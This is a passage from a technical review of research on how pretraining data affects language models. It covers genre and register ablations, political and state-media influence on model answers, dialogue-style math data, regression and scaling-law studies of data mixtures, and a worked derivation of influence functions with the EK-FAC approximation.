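| Summarization | 32.5 | 29.3 | 29.5 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 61.1 |
| Change in total score | | +6.37% | +3.22% | −1.40% | +6.52% |

The gain from newspapers comes entirely from two of the nine skills. The score for Norwegian language, which covers comma placement, grammar correction and idioms, rose by 20 points, and translation rose by 11. Scores for the other seven skills fell on average. All eight other selections lowered the translation score, including three that contained newspapers along with books, so something other than the newspapers, such as the form of the model's answers, may explain the rise in translation.

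Fiction lowered five of the nine scores. Its largest gain was in variation and readability, a score that combines a measure of repetitiveness with sentence length and the share of long words. That score rose by 7.8 percent, more than with any other selection. The tests may undervalue fiction, since none of them covers creative writing or understanding a plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new benchmarks that do. The selection contained novels and stories in general, so the result has little bearing on fiction about AI. The paper describes fiction as the only selection that made the model worse overall, but its scores also show a loss of about 1 percent for translated books. The models trained with fiction and with translated books have similar strengths and weaknesses, possibly because many of the translated books are fiction.

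The researchers did not continue training the base model for 10,000 more steps on its original mixture, so the gains combine the effects of the new text and of more training. All nine selections improved sentiment analysis and Norwegian language, and all nine worsened reading comprehension and summarization. These shared changes probably come more from a long final stretch of Norwegian prose than from any one genre. It is safer to compare the selections with each other, because each received the same number of steps. However, the corpora differ in size, with 5.3 billion words of fiction, 9.0 billion of newspapers and 12.4 billion of nonfiction, so the fiction model went through its books more than twice as often as the nonfiction model did.

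The project also compared models trained for the same number of steps. A model trained from scratch on all the copyrighted text and additional web text scored 6.73 percent higher than the base model. When the researchers repeated the comparison starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, the advantage shrank to 0.6 percent. Mistral 7B may already have learned from similar books and news, or a model with that much training may gain less from any additional text. Either way, the result from the smaller corpus may not carry over to models trained on trillions of tokens.

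#### Truthfulness, but not honesty

The fairness and truthfulness score rose by 3 points with nonfiction and fell by more than 5 with either fiction or newspapers. Factual content alone doesn't explain the rise, since newspapers are factual too. The score also combines a test of social bias with a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, so a change in it could come from either. After brief fine-tuning on instructions, the models trained on all the copyrighted text scored 4 points higher than their counterparts without it if they had started from Mistral 7B, but 4 points lower if they had started from scratch.

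None of these tests measures honesty, because the researchers did not establish what the models believed. The main studies of English news, partisan media and dialogue did not measure it either.

### News on its own, in English

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) sorted English web pages by register, linguists' term for a kind of text defined by the situation it is used in, such as a recipe, news report or interview. They trained a separate model with 1.71 billion parameters on each of twelve registers, for up to 100 billion tokens, and compared the models' average scores on nine benchmarks of common sense, science and general knowledge.

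News was among the worst kinds of training data. Descriptions of people and things did well, as did instructions, and opinion pieces such as reviews and blogs came fourth. The broader category of narrative, which includes news and personal blogs, did better than news alone. It did well on questions about social situations but barely exceeded chance on difficult science questions. News did better on a broad exam covering subjects such as politics and business.

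Myntti and colleagues point out that their result for news contrasts with the Norwegian one, but the two studies measured different things. The Norwegian gains came from grammar and translation, which the English benchmarks don't test. In the Norwegian study, too, newspapers lowered scores on common sense and reading comprehension. A model trained only on news also lacks what other text would have taught it, whereas the Norwegian model had already learned from a broad corpus. Few developers would train on news alone, so the Norwegian design is closer to the choice they face.

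A model trained on equal parts of instructions, descriptions, opinion, and texts that combine instruction with information scored higher than one trained on FineWeb, a widely used filtered web corpus. Leaving out opinion lowered the mixture's score a lot. Adding narrative lowered the average score slightly, and adding online discussions and then transcribed speech lowered it further. The total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so each addition left less room for the kinds of text that worked best, and the discussions themselves may have done no harm.

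### News and political leaning

In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Feng, Park and colleagues tested whether partisan text changes a language model's political leaning. They assembled six corpora of similar size, three from news outlets and three from Reddit communities. Each set of three had a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning corpus. They filtered out probable hate speech, then continued training two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus.

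They measured political leaning with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on a social and an economic scale, each from −10 to 10. RoBERTa predicts missing words, so they had it fill the gap in a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as *agree* and *disagree*. GPT-2 wrote a reply, and a separate model judged whether the reply expressed agreement.

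Left-leaning text generally moved the models to the left and right-leaning text moved them to the right, but most shifts were small. News moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points on the social scale and 0.90 on the economic scale. Reddit text moved it by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic scale. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03. Training for longer on more partisan text did not push the model to either extreme.

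The researchers then fine-tuned the original RoBERTa and four partisan versions to detect hate speech and misinformation, using the same labeled examples for all five. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed. On misinformation, the original scored 88.8 percent, the version trained on left-leaning news 88.6, and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit 86.0. The differences were clearer for particular targets. The left-leaning versions were better at recognizing hate speech against Black and LGBTQ+ people, while the right-leaning ones tended to do better when the targets were white people or men. Accuracy on hate speech against Black people was 89.9 percent after training on left-leaning news and 88.0 percent after training on right-leaning Reddit. The left-leaning versions were also stricter about misinformation from right-leaning outlets than from left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning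 versions showed the opposite pattern.

This is transfer, since the partisan text contained no labeled examples of either task. But differences of one or two points are modest, and RoBERTa is a small model trained to fill in blanks, very unlike a current assistant. Critics have also called the political compass test's statements vague and its scoring unclear. The experiment is best read as early evidence that opinions in ordinary news can affect a model's later judgments.

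#### Political content in open corpora

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training data of three open models: Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used language models to classify each document's political leaning and its position on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. About 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the example answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3, the ratio was 6.3 to 1.

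They also asked the models to respond to 239 policy statements from European voting guides, 2,160 times each, with varied wording. Across the eight issues, the models' positions had an average correlation of 0.88 with those in the data. The correlation was weakest for Pythia, at 0.66, which was not statistically significant. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about 32 US Supreme Court cases: the models' leanings matched their training data but did not correlate strongly with public opinion in surveys.

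Ceron and colleagues stress that their correlation does not prove causation. The four pretraining corpora also resemble each other even more than the models resemble their data, with an average correlation of 0.96. A model would therefore probably agree almost as well with a corpus it was never trained on. The result fits the idea that models absorb political positions from pretraining, but it can't show that a different corpus would have produced a model with different positions.

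#### State media

An experiment with state media comes closer to showing cause. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued training the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on news articles scripted by the Chinese government, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. They then fine-tuned all the versions on the same English instructions, asked them 144 questions about China, and had GPT-4o judge which answers were more favorable to the Chinese government.

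After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese. All three kinds of text increased favorability, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text in general. But scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news about similar events, so subject matter alone cannot explain the difference. The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to languages that share characters with Chinese, such as Japanese.

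The experiment may overstate the effect the same articles would have when mixed into ordinary pretraining. The model saw them at the end of training, when documents tend to have the most influence, and had little other Chinese text to counterbalance them. Such text is common in ordinary pretraining data, however. Waight and colleagues found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training corpus, shared long passages with state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 percent of Uyghur web data.

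### Dialogue

Children learn to speak mostly from conversation, and from far fewer words than a language model needs. The BabyLM challenge invites researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, which is closer to the amount a child receives. Researchers can then test whether conversation is an unusually efficient source of language.

*Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) compared about 29 million words of talk between children and their caregivers with similar amounts of Wikipedia, film subtitles and the mixed BabyLM corpus. The talk with children had no special value as training data, which suggests that children's advantage over models comes from how they learn rather than what they hear. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a model with 135 million parameters trained only on about 10 million words of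 such dialogue. It did poorly on most standard BabyLM tests but was good at recognizing which reply belongs in a conversation, which is at most transfer to a task closely related to its training data. Results from models this small cannot show how dialogue would affect reasoning or values in a large one.

#### Rewriting mathematics as conversation

Natural dialogue differs from other text in both form and content. In *MIND*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) changed the form but kept the source material the same. They used the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to rewrite mathematical web pages as conversations in seven styles, such as a teacher talking with a student or two students working together.

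They then continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, two thirds of them mathematical text and the rest ordinary web pages. Only the mathematical text changed between versions, so this is a fixed-budget comparison. All the versions below started from the same 4 billion tokens of web pages. The last column shows the average over ten tests of common sense, logic and reading.

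| Form of the mathematical text | GSM8K | MATH | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original web pages | 13.0 | 4.9 | 52.9 |
| Rephrased, not as dialogue | 11.7 | 5.5 | 53.6 |
| Two professors | 13.5 | 4.5 | 53.2 |
| Expert and layperson | 17.7 | 5.5 | 54.9 |
| Teacher and student | 22.7 | 6.0 | 54.8 |
| Joint problem solving | 24.7 | 6.2 | 54.9 |
| All seven styles combined | 26.4 | 7.2 | 55.4 |

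The combined conversations doubled the score on GSM8K's word problems. They raised scores on the harder MATH problems and on general reasoning by only 2 or 3 points. Truthfulness was one of the ten general tests, but the effect on it is hard to judge from an average over all ten.

Conversations between two professors gave almost no benefit, even though they are dialogues. Akter and colleagues noticed that the professors assumed each other's knowledge and explained little, and that their conversations stayed closer to the wording of the original pages than the other styles did. The successful styles included someone who needed an explanation, or several people working out an answer. Turn-taking by itself therefore does not seem to help. The benefit probably comes from the additional explanation, which the rewriting model supplied and the web pages lacked.

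The model being trained may simply have learned mathematics from the larger model that wrote the problem-solving conversations. To test this, the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 write them instead. The GSM8K score was 22.4, only slightly below the 24.7 achieved with the larger model. The size of the model that writes the conversations evidently matters little, although even the 8-billion-parameter version was a finished assistant and probably much better at word problems than the model it helped to train.

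Repetition could also explain some of the gain. The training run used 33 billion tokens of mathematics, so the model saw the original 4 billion tokens about eight times, whereas the seven styles together provided enough text to avoid repetition. When the researchers used the full collection of 14.7 billion tokens, training on the original pages raised the GSM8K score to 20.5, and training on conversations between two students raised it to 27.3. The advantage of conversation remained at about 7 points with much less repetition. A comparison with equally detailed explanations written in a single voice would show whether the second speaker adds anything.

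## Comparisons across many models and mixtures

A controlled training run tests one change to one model, and runs of a useful size are too expensive to repeat often. Observational studies instead compare the many models that developers have already released, which were trained on different mixtures. Researchers record each model's size, its number of training tokens and the share of each domain in its data, then fit a regression (a formula or program that predicts benchmark scores from these records). If models trained on more code do better on some benchmark than other models of similar size and training length, the regression will detect the pattern, but it does not establish whether the code caused the higher scores.

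### Ninety-two released models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, collected 92 pretrained models that had not been post-trained, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. From papers and documentation, they recorded each model's architecture and the percentages of web pages, code, books, reference works and academic text in its training data. Many developers publish little of this information, so the researchers also looked for traces of the data in what the models write, since a model trained mostly on web pages should mostly produce text like web pages. They gave each model only the marker that begins a document, had it write 5,000 to 10,000 texts, and used GPT-4o-mini to sort the texts into domains.

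For each benchmark, they fitted one regression that used only size and token count and another that could also use the other features. Both used decision trees, which can capture effects that level off or reverse. The table shows how far off the predictions were, on average, for models left out of the fitting.

| Benchmark | Error with size and tokens only (points) | Error with other features added (points) | Reduction |
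|---|---|---|---|
| Lambada (last word of a passage) | 9.51 | 6.85 | 28% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 2.75 | 2.29 | 17% |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 6.04 | 5.10 | 16% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 8.08 | 6.93 | 14% |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 3.39 | 3.09 | 9% |

Across all the benchmarks, the extra features reduced the regression's prediction error by 3 to 28 percent. This reduction doesn't measure how much of a model's ability comes from its data, and some of the extra features describe architecture rather than data. The researchers also seem to have chosen the features using the same error they reported, which favors the larger set. Their significance tests refit the regression on the same 92 models with different random splits, so the improvement may be smaller for new models.

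The share of code was among the most useful features. Models with more than 20 to 25 percent code tended to do better on HumanEval and worse on language benchmarks, and Liu, Bertsch and colleagues suggest 15 to 25 percent as a compromise. They tested this on models with 460 million parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens, and measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts the correct answer. Raising the share of code from 10 to 20 percent lowered the loss on HumanEval from 1.53 to 1.35, and at 25 and 30 percent it was 1.33. The loss on Lambada, a language benchmark, rose only from 3.41 to 3.43 between 10 and 30 percent code.

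### Web text and truthfulness

The same regression linked web text to lower scores on TruthfulQA. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin, Hilton and Evans call such answers imitative falsehoods, meaning false statements that are likely given the training text. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, possibly because those models had learned the training text best. Web text could plausibly make imitative falsehoods more common, since people repeat many myths online.

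Liu, Bertsch and colleagues used a multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to true and false answers. A high score means that the model favors true answers, but it doesn't show that the model is honest. In the original version, where models write their own answers, "No comment" counts as truthful even if the model could have given the answer. A test of honesty would have to determine whether a model "knows" an answer, which Lin and colleagues acknowledged would be hard to do systematically.

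The evidence that web data lowers truthfulness is also weak. The final regression for TruthfulQA used the share of web-like text in what the models wrote, not the share of web pages that developers reported. In the check runs, accuracy was 28.86 percent with 30 percent web data, 28.40 with 50 percent and 28.03 with 90 percent. Accuracy fell as the web share rose, but the whole drop is about seven questions out of 817, and the sampling error for each score is about 1.6 points. A second measure, based on the gap in probability between true and false answers, was best at 50 percent web data. The training budget was fixed, so less web text also meant more books, code and academic papers.

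### What else could explain the associations

Developers who use less web text often make other unusual choices. Microsoft and Hugging Face, for example, trained their Phi and SmolLM models partly on synthetic data. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues noticed that these models generate more question words than others, which suggests that their training data contained many questions and answers. Such a model would probably generate fewer web-like texts, and it has also been trained on textbook-style answers. If it does well on TruthfulQA, the synthetic answers may be the reason. A regression can adjust for this only if it includes a measure of synthetic data and enough models that differ in web text or synthetic data but not both.

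The estimates of data shares are also uncertain. The share of web-like text in the models' writing correlated with the share in their training data at 0.92, but the researchers could check this only for models trained on three open corpora. For books, the correlation was 0.37. Published breakdowns can also be coarse. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, gives developers credit for reporting the main domains if their breakdown is finer than "internet data".

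Models from one family are also not independent observations. At least 22 of the 92 models were trained on the Pile, a public corpus, or on a deduplicated copy of it. They differ greatly in size but hardly at all in data, so they provide about as much evidence on mixtures as two models would. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, accounts for this by giving each family its own starting level and rate of improvement with size. Without such terms, a regression treats related models as independent, which makes its confidence intervals too narrow. Predictions can also look more accurate than they are if Pile models appear in both the fitting set and the test set, because the data shares identify the family and the regression can predict a model's scores from those of its relatives.

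The finding on code has the strongest support, because Aryabumi and colleagues also found, in controlled runs, that a moderate share of code did little harm to language tasks and a very large share did a lot. The best share for language alone was about 8 percent in the regression and 25 percent in the controlled runs, but performance changes so little in this range that the difference may not matter. The finding on web text and truthfulness has no comparable support and is best treated as a hypothesis.

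### Many small models on chosen mixtures

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by choosing the mixtures themselves. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, trained 512 tiny models, with one million parameters each, on random mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile. They then fitted a regression that predicts a model's loss on web text from the 17 shares. Its simplest form is

$$\text{loss} = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{17}x_{17},$$

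where each $x$ is a domain's share and each $w$ measures how the loss changes as that share grows. A fitted regression can score a million imaginary mixtures in seconds, and the researchers averaged the 100 best to get a mixture for a large model.

They tested the predictions on 64 models with one billion parameters, trained on new mixtures. The linear formula's ranking of these mixtures correlated with the true ranking at 0.88, and a version built from decision trees reached 0.97. The 512 small runs together took about 2 percent of the computation of one large run. The choice of mixture moderately affected the large models, whose average benchmark scores ranged from 43.7 to 47.9.

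A model trained on web pages alone did surprisingly well, averaging 46.8, compared with 47.3 for one trained on the mixture from *RegMix* and 45.1 for one trained on the mixture chosen by the Pile's creators. The benchmarks covered common sense, reading, logic and science but not misconceptions, so these scores are consistent with the link between web text and lower truthfulness. Someone who picks a mixture by these scores would not notice a loss of truthfulness.

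### A formula with interactions between domains

The linear formula gives each domain a fixed value, whatever else is in the mixture, so it would miss an effect such as code being more useful alongside mathematics. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, proposed a formula that can express such effects. They fitted it to 52 released models, so their study is mainly observational. However, 30 of the models come from DataDecide, a project that includes versions of one corpus with code, mathematics or Reddit text removed.

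They started from a standard scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss $L$ from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L = L_\infty + A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}.$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grows. A larger $\beta$ means that additional data helps more, but the law treats all tokens alike. The new formula has separate values for each benchmark $j$ and multiplies the data term by $F_j$, the product of one factor for each domain $k$:

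$$L_j = L_{\infty,j} + A_j N^{-\alpha_j} + F_j\,B_j D^{-\beta_j}, \quad\text{where}\quad F_j = \prod_k (u_k D)^{-\gamma_{j,k}u_k}.$$

Here $u_k$ is the domain's share of the tokens, so $u_kD$ is the number of tokens from that domain. The domain-to-benchmark term, $\gamma_{j,k}$, is positive if the domain lowers the loss on that benchmark faster than the total number of tokens would predict, and negative if it does so more slowly. For HumanEval, the estimates were 1.34 for mathematics, 0.47 for code and −0.90 for books. In a separate fit of the standard law to the DataDecide models, removing code lowered $\beta$ on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. Without code, doubling the data would therefore reduce the data term by 12 percent instead of 27 percent.

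Surprisingly, mathematics data helps programming more than code data does. This may be partly because the domain labeled mathematics includes the Algebraic Stack, a collection of mathematical source code.

#### Effective data size

The domain-to-domain term, $\sigma_{k,k'}$, describes what two domains contribute only when both are present. Hamidieh and colleagues express it as a change in the effective data size, the number of tokens the corpus appears to contain for a given benchmark:

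$$\log D_j^{\text{eff}} = \log D + \sum_{k<k'}(\gamma_{j,k}+\gamma_{j,k'})\,\sigma_{k,k'}\,s_{k,k'}.$$

The quantity $s_{k,k'}$ is approximately the logarithm of the number of tokens in the smaller of the two domains, and is zero if either is missing. The factor $D^{-\beta_j}$ then uses $D_j^{\text{eff}}$ in place of $D$.

Suppose a corpus has 100 billion tokens, including 20 billion of code and 10 billion of mathematics. Let the two $\gamma$ values add up to 0.2, let $\sigma$ be 0.1, and ignore all other pairs. These values are invented. The researchers ranked and rescaled the scores before fitting, which makes the published values hard to convert into tokens. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is about 23, so the pair adds 0.2 × 0.1 × 23 = 0.46 to the logarithm of the effective size. The effective size is then 100 × $e^{0.46}$, or about 158 billion tokens. The next table shows what happens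 if web text replaces some of the mathematics.

| Mathematics in the corpus | Effective data size |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 158 billion |
| 1 billion tokens | 151 billion |
| 1 million tokens | 132 billion |
| None | 100 billion |

Under the formula, a million tokens, or about ten books, provides more than half of the bonus. This hard-to-believe result follows from the use of a logarithm. The formula may work well for mixtures like those in the fitted models and still be a poor guide to mixtures with only a trace of some domain.

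#### How well the formula predicts

Information about domains improves the predictions. For HumanEval, the standard law explains 41 percent of the variation in scores among held-out models, while the version with domain-to-benchmark terms explains 92 percent. The domain-to-domain terms add very little, raising the median across benchmarks from 90.6 to 91.2 percent and slightly lowering the mean. A rival formula without such terms, refitted to the same models, reaches a median of 91.0 percent.

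The strongest positive pairs were code with science and code with mathematics, and the clearest negative pair was mathematics with books. Eight domains form 28 pairs, which is a lot to estimate from 52 models, and the models' mixtures do not vary much. Two directions, one of them mostly the share of code, explain 95 percent of the variation between mixtures. The shares of books, science and legal text tend to rise and fall together, so it is hard to tell from the data which of the three matters.

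Hamidieh and colleagues then trained small models on the mixtures their formula predicted to be best and worst for three benchmarks, and on a balanced mixture. For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was half mathematics and 40 percent code, and the predicted worst was half books and 40 percent encyclopedia text. The scores are in bits per byte, a form of loss on the correct answer, so lower is better.

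| Benchmark | Parameters | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 30 million | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval | 150 million | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K | 30 million | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K | 150 million | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 30 million | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 150 million | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

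The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst every time. But the balanced mixture beat the predicted best on IFEval at the smaller size, and the balanced mixture did worse than the predicted worst on GSM8K at the larger size. The formula gets the large contrasts right, though most people could have predicted without it that code would improve programming more than books would. The researchers chose these mixtures using only the domain-to-benchmark terms, so the experiment did not test the interactions between domains.

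### Whether small-model predictions hold at larger scale

*RegMix* assumes that mixtures keep their ranking as models grow. *AutoScale*, also from 2024, presented evidence against this and concluded that the best mixture depends on scale. In *Olmix*, the method used to choose Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) tested how small the models can be. They trained small models and one-billion-parameter models on the same mixtures of web topics and compared the rankings. The correlation with the larger models' ranking was above 0.89 for models with at least 15 million parameters, but only 0.73 for one-million-parameter models, the size used in *RegMix*. The conflict may arise because *RegMix* predicted the loss on web text, while *Olmix* averaged 52 tasks that included mathematics and code.

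Some failures come from the setup of the small runs rather than the size of the models. A corpus of 100 million tokens that makes up half of a one-billion-token run is read five times. In a 16-billion-token run with the same share, it is read 80 times, and the model gains little from the later readings. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small set of Wikipedia articles with web text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the estimate of the best share of web text was off by 85 percentage points when it came from training on a sixteenth of the tokens. When they also cut the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth, so that the number of readings matched the full run, the error fell to 10 points.

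Their correction mainly saves computation. Extrapolating from two ordinary runs of different lengths gave an error of 9 points, using 19 percent of the full run's token budget. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction made the prediction from a single short run worse.

The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, can also change the result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 datasets using a model with 125 million parameters. They compared this ranking with the ranking from a one-billion-parameter model whose settings they had tuned separately for each dataset, as a developer would. With a common learning rate, the two rankings differed greatly. In one case, slightly increasing the small model's learning rate reversed the order of two versions of the same web corpus.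 With a far lower rate, the correlation between the rankings rose above 0.95. Researchers usually use the same settings for all datasets to make a comparison fair, but those settings may suit some datasets better than others.

Another approach tries to predict how the best mixture changes with scale. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, developed a law that includes domain shares, model size and token count. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, let the effect of the mixture depend on model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a direct test of a law fitted only to small runs. The mixture predicted to be best for a model with 700 million parameters did better than the one predicted to be best for 200 million. When two models are close in size, the change may be small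 enough to ignore. In *MergeMix* (2026), a midtraining mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked at 16 billion, where it beat a mixture tuned by hand.

All of these methods work only for behavior that small models already show to some degree. More than half of the models in the study by Hamidieh and colleagues solved no HumanEval problems, so the researchers had to use the loss on a correct solution instead. Across models, that loss correlated at only −0.54 with the share of problems solved. Honesty would be much harder to predict this way, because a test for lying works only on a model with stable beliefs, and a model with a few million parameters can barely answer the questions. A developer who wanted to use small runs to choose alignment data would first have to find a measurement on small models that predicts how a large one will behave.

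## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training document

Comparing training mixtures can show that a domain matters, but not which of its documents do. Measuring one document's effect exactly requires removing it from the training data, retraining the model from scratch, and comparing the two models' answers. Testing a million documents this way would take a million training runs. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) call this test intractable for models and datasets of any interesting size.

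An influence function estimates the effect of a training document using a single trained model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to see how much one observation changes a fitted model, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied it to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

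### From retraining to a formula

Let $\theta$ stand for all the model's parameters, $z_i$ for one of the $N$ training examples, and $L(z_i,\theta)$ for the loss on that example. Training looks for the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss. Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, so the derivation starts with a gradual one and gives a single example $z_m$ some extra weight $\epsilon$:

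$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta).$$

When $\epsilon = 0$, this is the original model. Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ adds a second copy of the example, and setting it to $-1/N$ removes the example by canceling its term in the average.

The gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases. At a minimum the slopes cancel, so for every value of $\epsilon$

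$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla L(z_i,\theta^*(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*(\epsilon)) = 0.$$

Differentiating this equation with respect to $\epsilon$, at $\epsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z_m,\theta^*) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. The example's gradient points in the direction that increases its loss fastest, and the minus sign reverses that direction because training lowers the loss. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, converts the gradient into a change in the parameters. The parameters shift far in directions where the loss is flat but barely shift where it curves steeply, because a small move there greatly raises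 the loss on the other examples.

Researchers usually care about an output rather than the parameters. Call it $f(\theta)$, for example the log-probability of a certain answer. By the chain rule, the influence of $z_m$ on that output is

$$I_f(z_m) = -\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta^*),$$

where $\top$ means that matching entries of the two lists are multiplied and added up. Adding a copy of the example changes $f$ by about $I_f/N$, and removing the example changes it by about $-I_f/N$.

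### A worked example

If we fit a single number $\theta$ to the observations 1, 2, 3 and 6 by minimizing the average of the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$, the best fit is the mean, 3. The Hessian is 1 because each observation's loss has a second derivative of 1. The gradient at the observation 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so $\theta$ changes at a rate of −1 × (−3) = 3 per unit of extra weight $\epsilon$ on that observation. Removing the 6 means setting $\epsilon$ to −1/4, so the predicted shift is −0.75 and the predicted new value is 2.25. The true mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

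The prediction falls short because it follows a straight line where the real response is a curve. In this problem the exact response is

$$\theta^*(\epsilon) = 3 + \frac{3\epsilon}{1+\epsilon},$$

and the influence function leaves out the division by $1+\epsilon$. Once the 6 is gone, only three observations hold the parameter in place, so the curvature drops from 1 to 0.75, while the formula still uses 1. Dividing the predicted shift by 0.75 gives −1, the right answer. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, show that this correction, which recomputes the Hessian without the removed data, is exact when the loss is quadratic. When fitting a mean to $N$ observations, the uncorrected formula captures a fraction $1-1/N$ of the true shift. With a million observations the error from removing one is negligible.

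The chain rule introduces a second error. Suppose the output is the loss on a new observation, 2. This loss starts at 0.5, and its slope at $\theta = 3$ is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower it by 0.75, to $-0.25$, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss after removal is 0, a fall of 0.5.

### Scaling up to billions of parameters

Neural networks don't meet the assumptions of this derivation. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the Hessian may have directions with zero or negative curvature. If any direction has zero curvature, the Hessian has no inverse, and where the curvature is negative, the inverse doesn't describe how the parameters would respond. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace $H$ with a related matrix, $G$, that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant to the curvature in every direction, which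 is called damping.

With these repairs, the score instead estimates how the finished model would shift if one example were weighted more heavily while a penalty kept the model's parameters and outputs close to their current values. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match actual retraining poorly in neural networks. They expect the method to miss large reorganizations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

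The size of the matrix is the next obstacle. For 52 billion parameters, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which works in three steps:

1. It treats the layers as independent, so that each layer has its own, much smaller matrix.
2. It builds each layer's matrix from two smaller ones. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have a trillion entries. The two smaller matrices have a million each.
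3. The two matrices define a million directions in which the weights can move. EK-FAC measures the curvature along each direction from data, which corrects some of the error from the second step. Inverting the matrix then only requires dividing by these million values.

Even this is a lot to store, since Ruis and colleagues had to estimate about 70 billion numbers for a model with 7 billion parameters. Both teams also computed influence only through the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of the network that process each token separately. They treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed, so the scores would leave out any effect that runs through attention.

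Once the curvature has been estimated, the remaining compute goes to scoring the training documents. Scoring a document requires its gradient, which takes a forward and a backward pass through the model, as in training. Ranking an entire corpus for one query (a prompt with its answer) therefore takes about as much compute as pretraining.

Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. The first was to score only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, which takes little compute but misses influential texts that are worded differently. The second was to process many queries at once, because a document's gradient is the same for every query and only has to be computed once. Ruis and colleagues took the second route with about 80 queries and a sample of 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) drawn evenly from across pretraining. A sample preserves the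 proportions of the domains but can easily leave out the most influential document for a given answer.

### Gradient similarity and TrackStar

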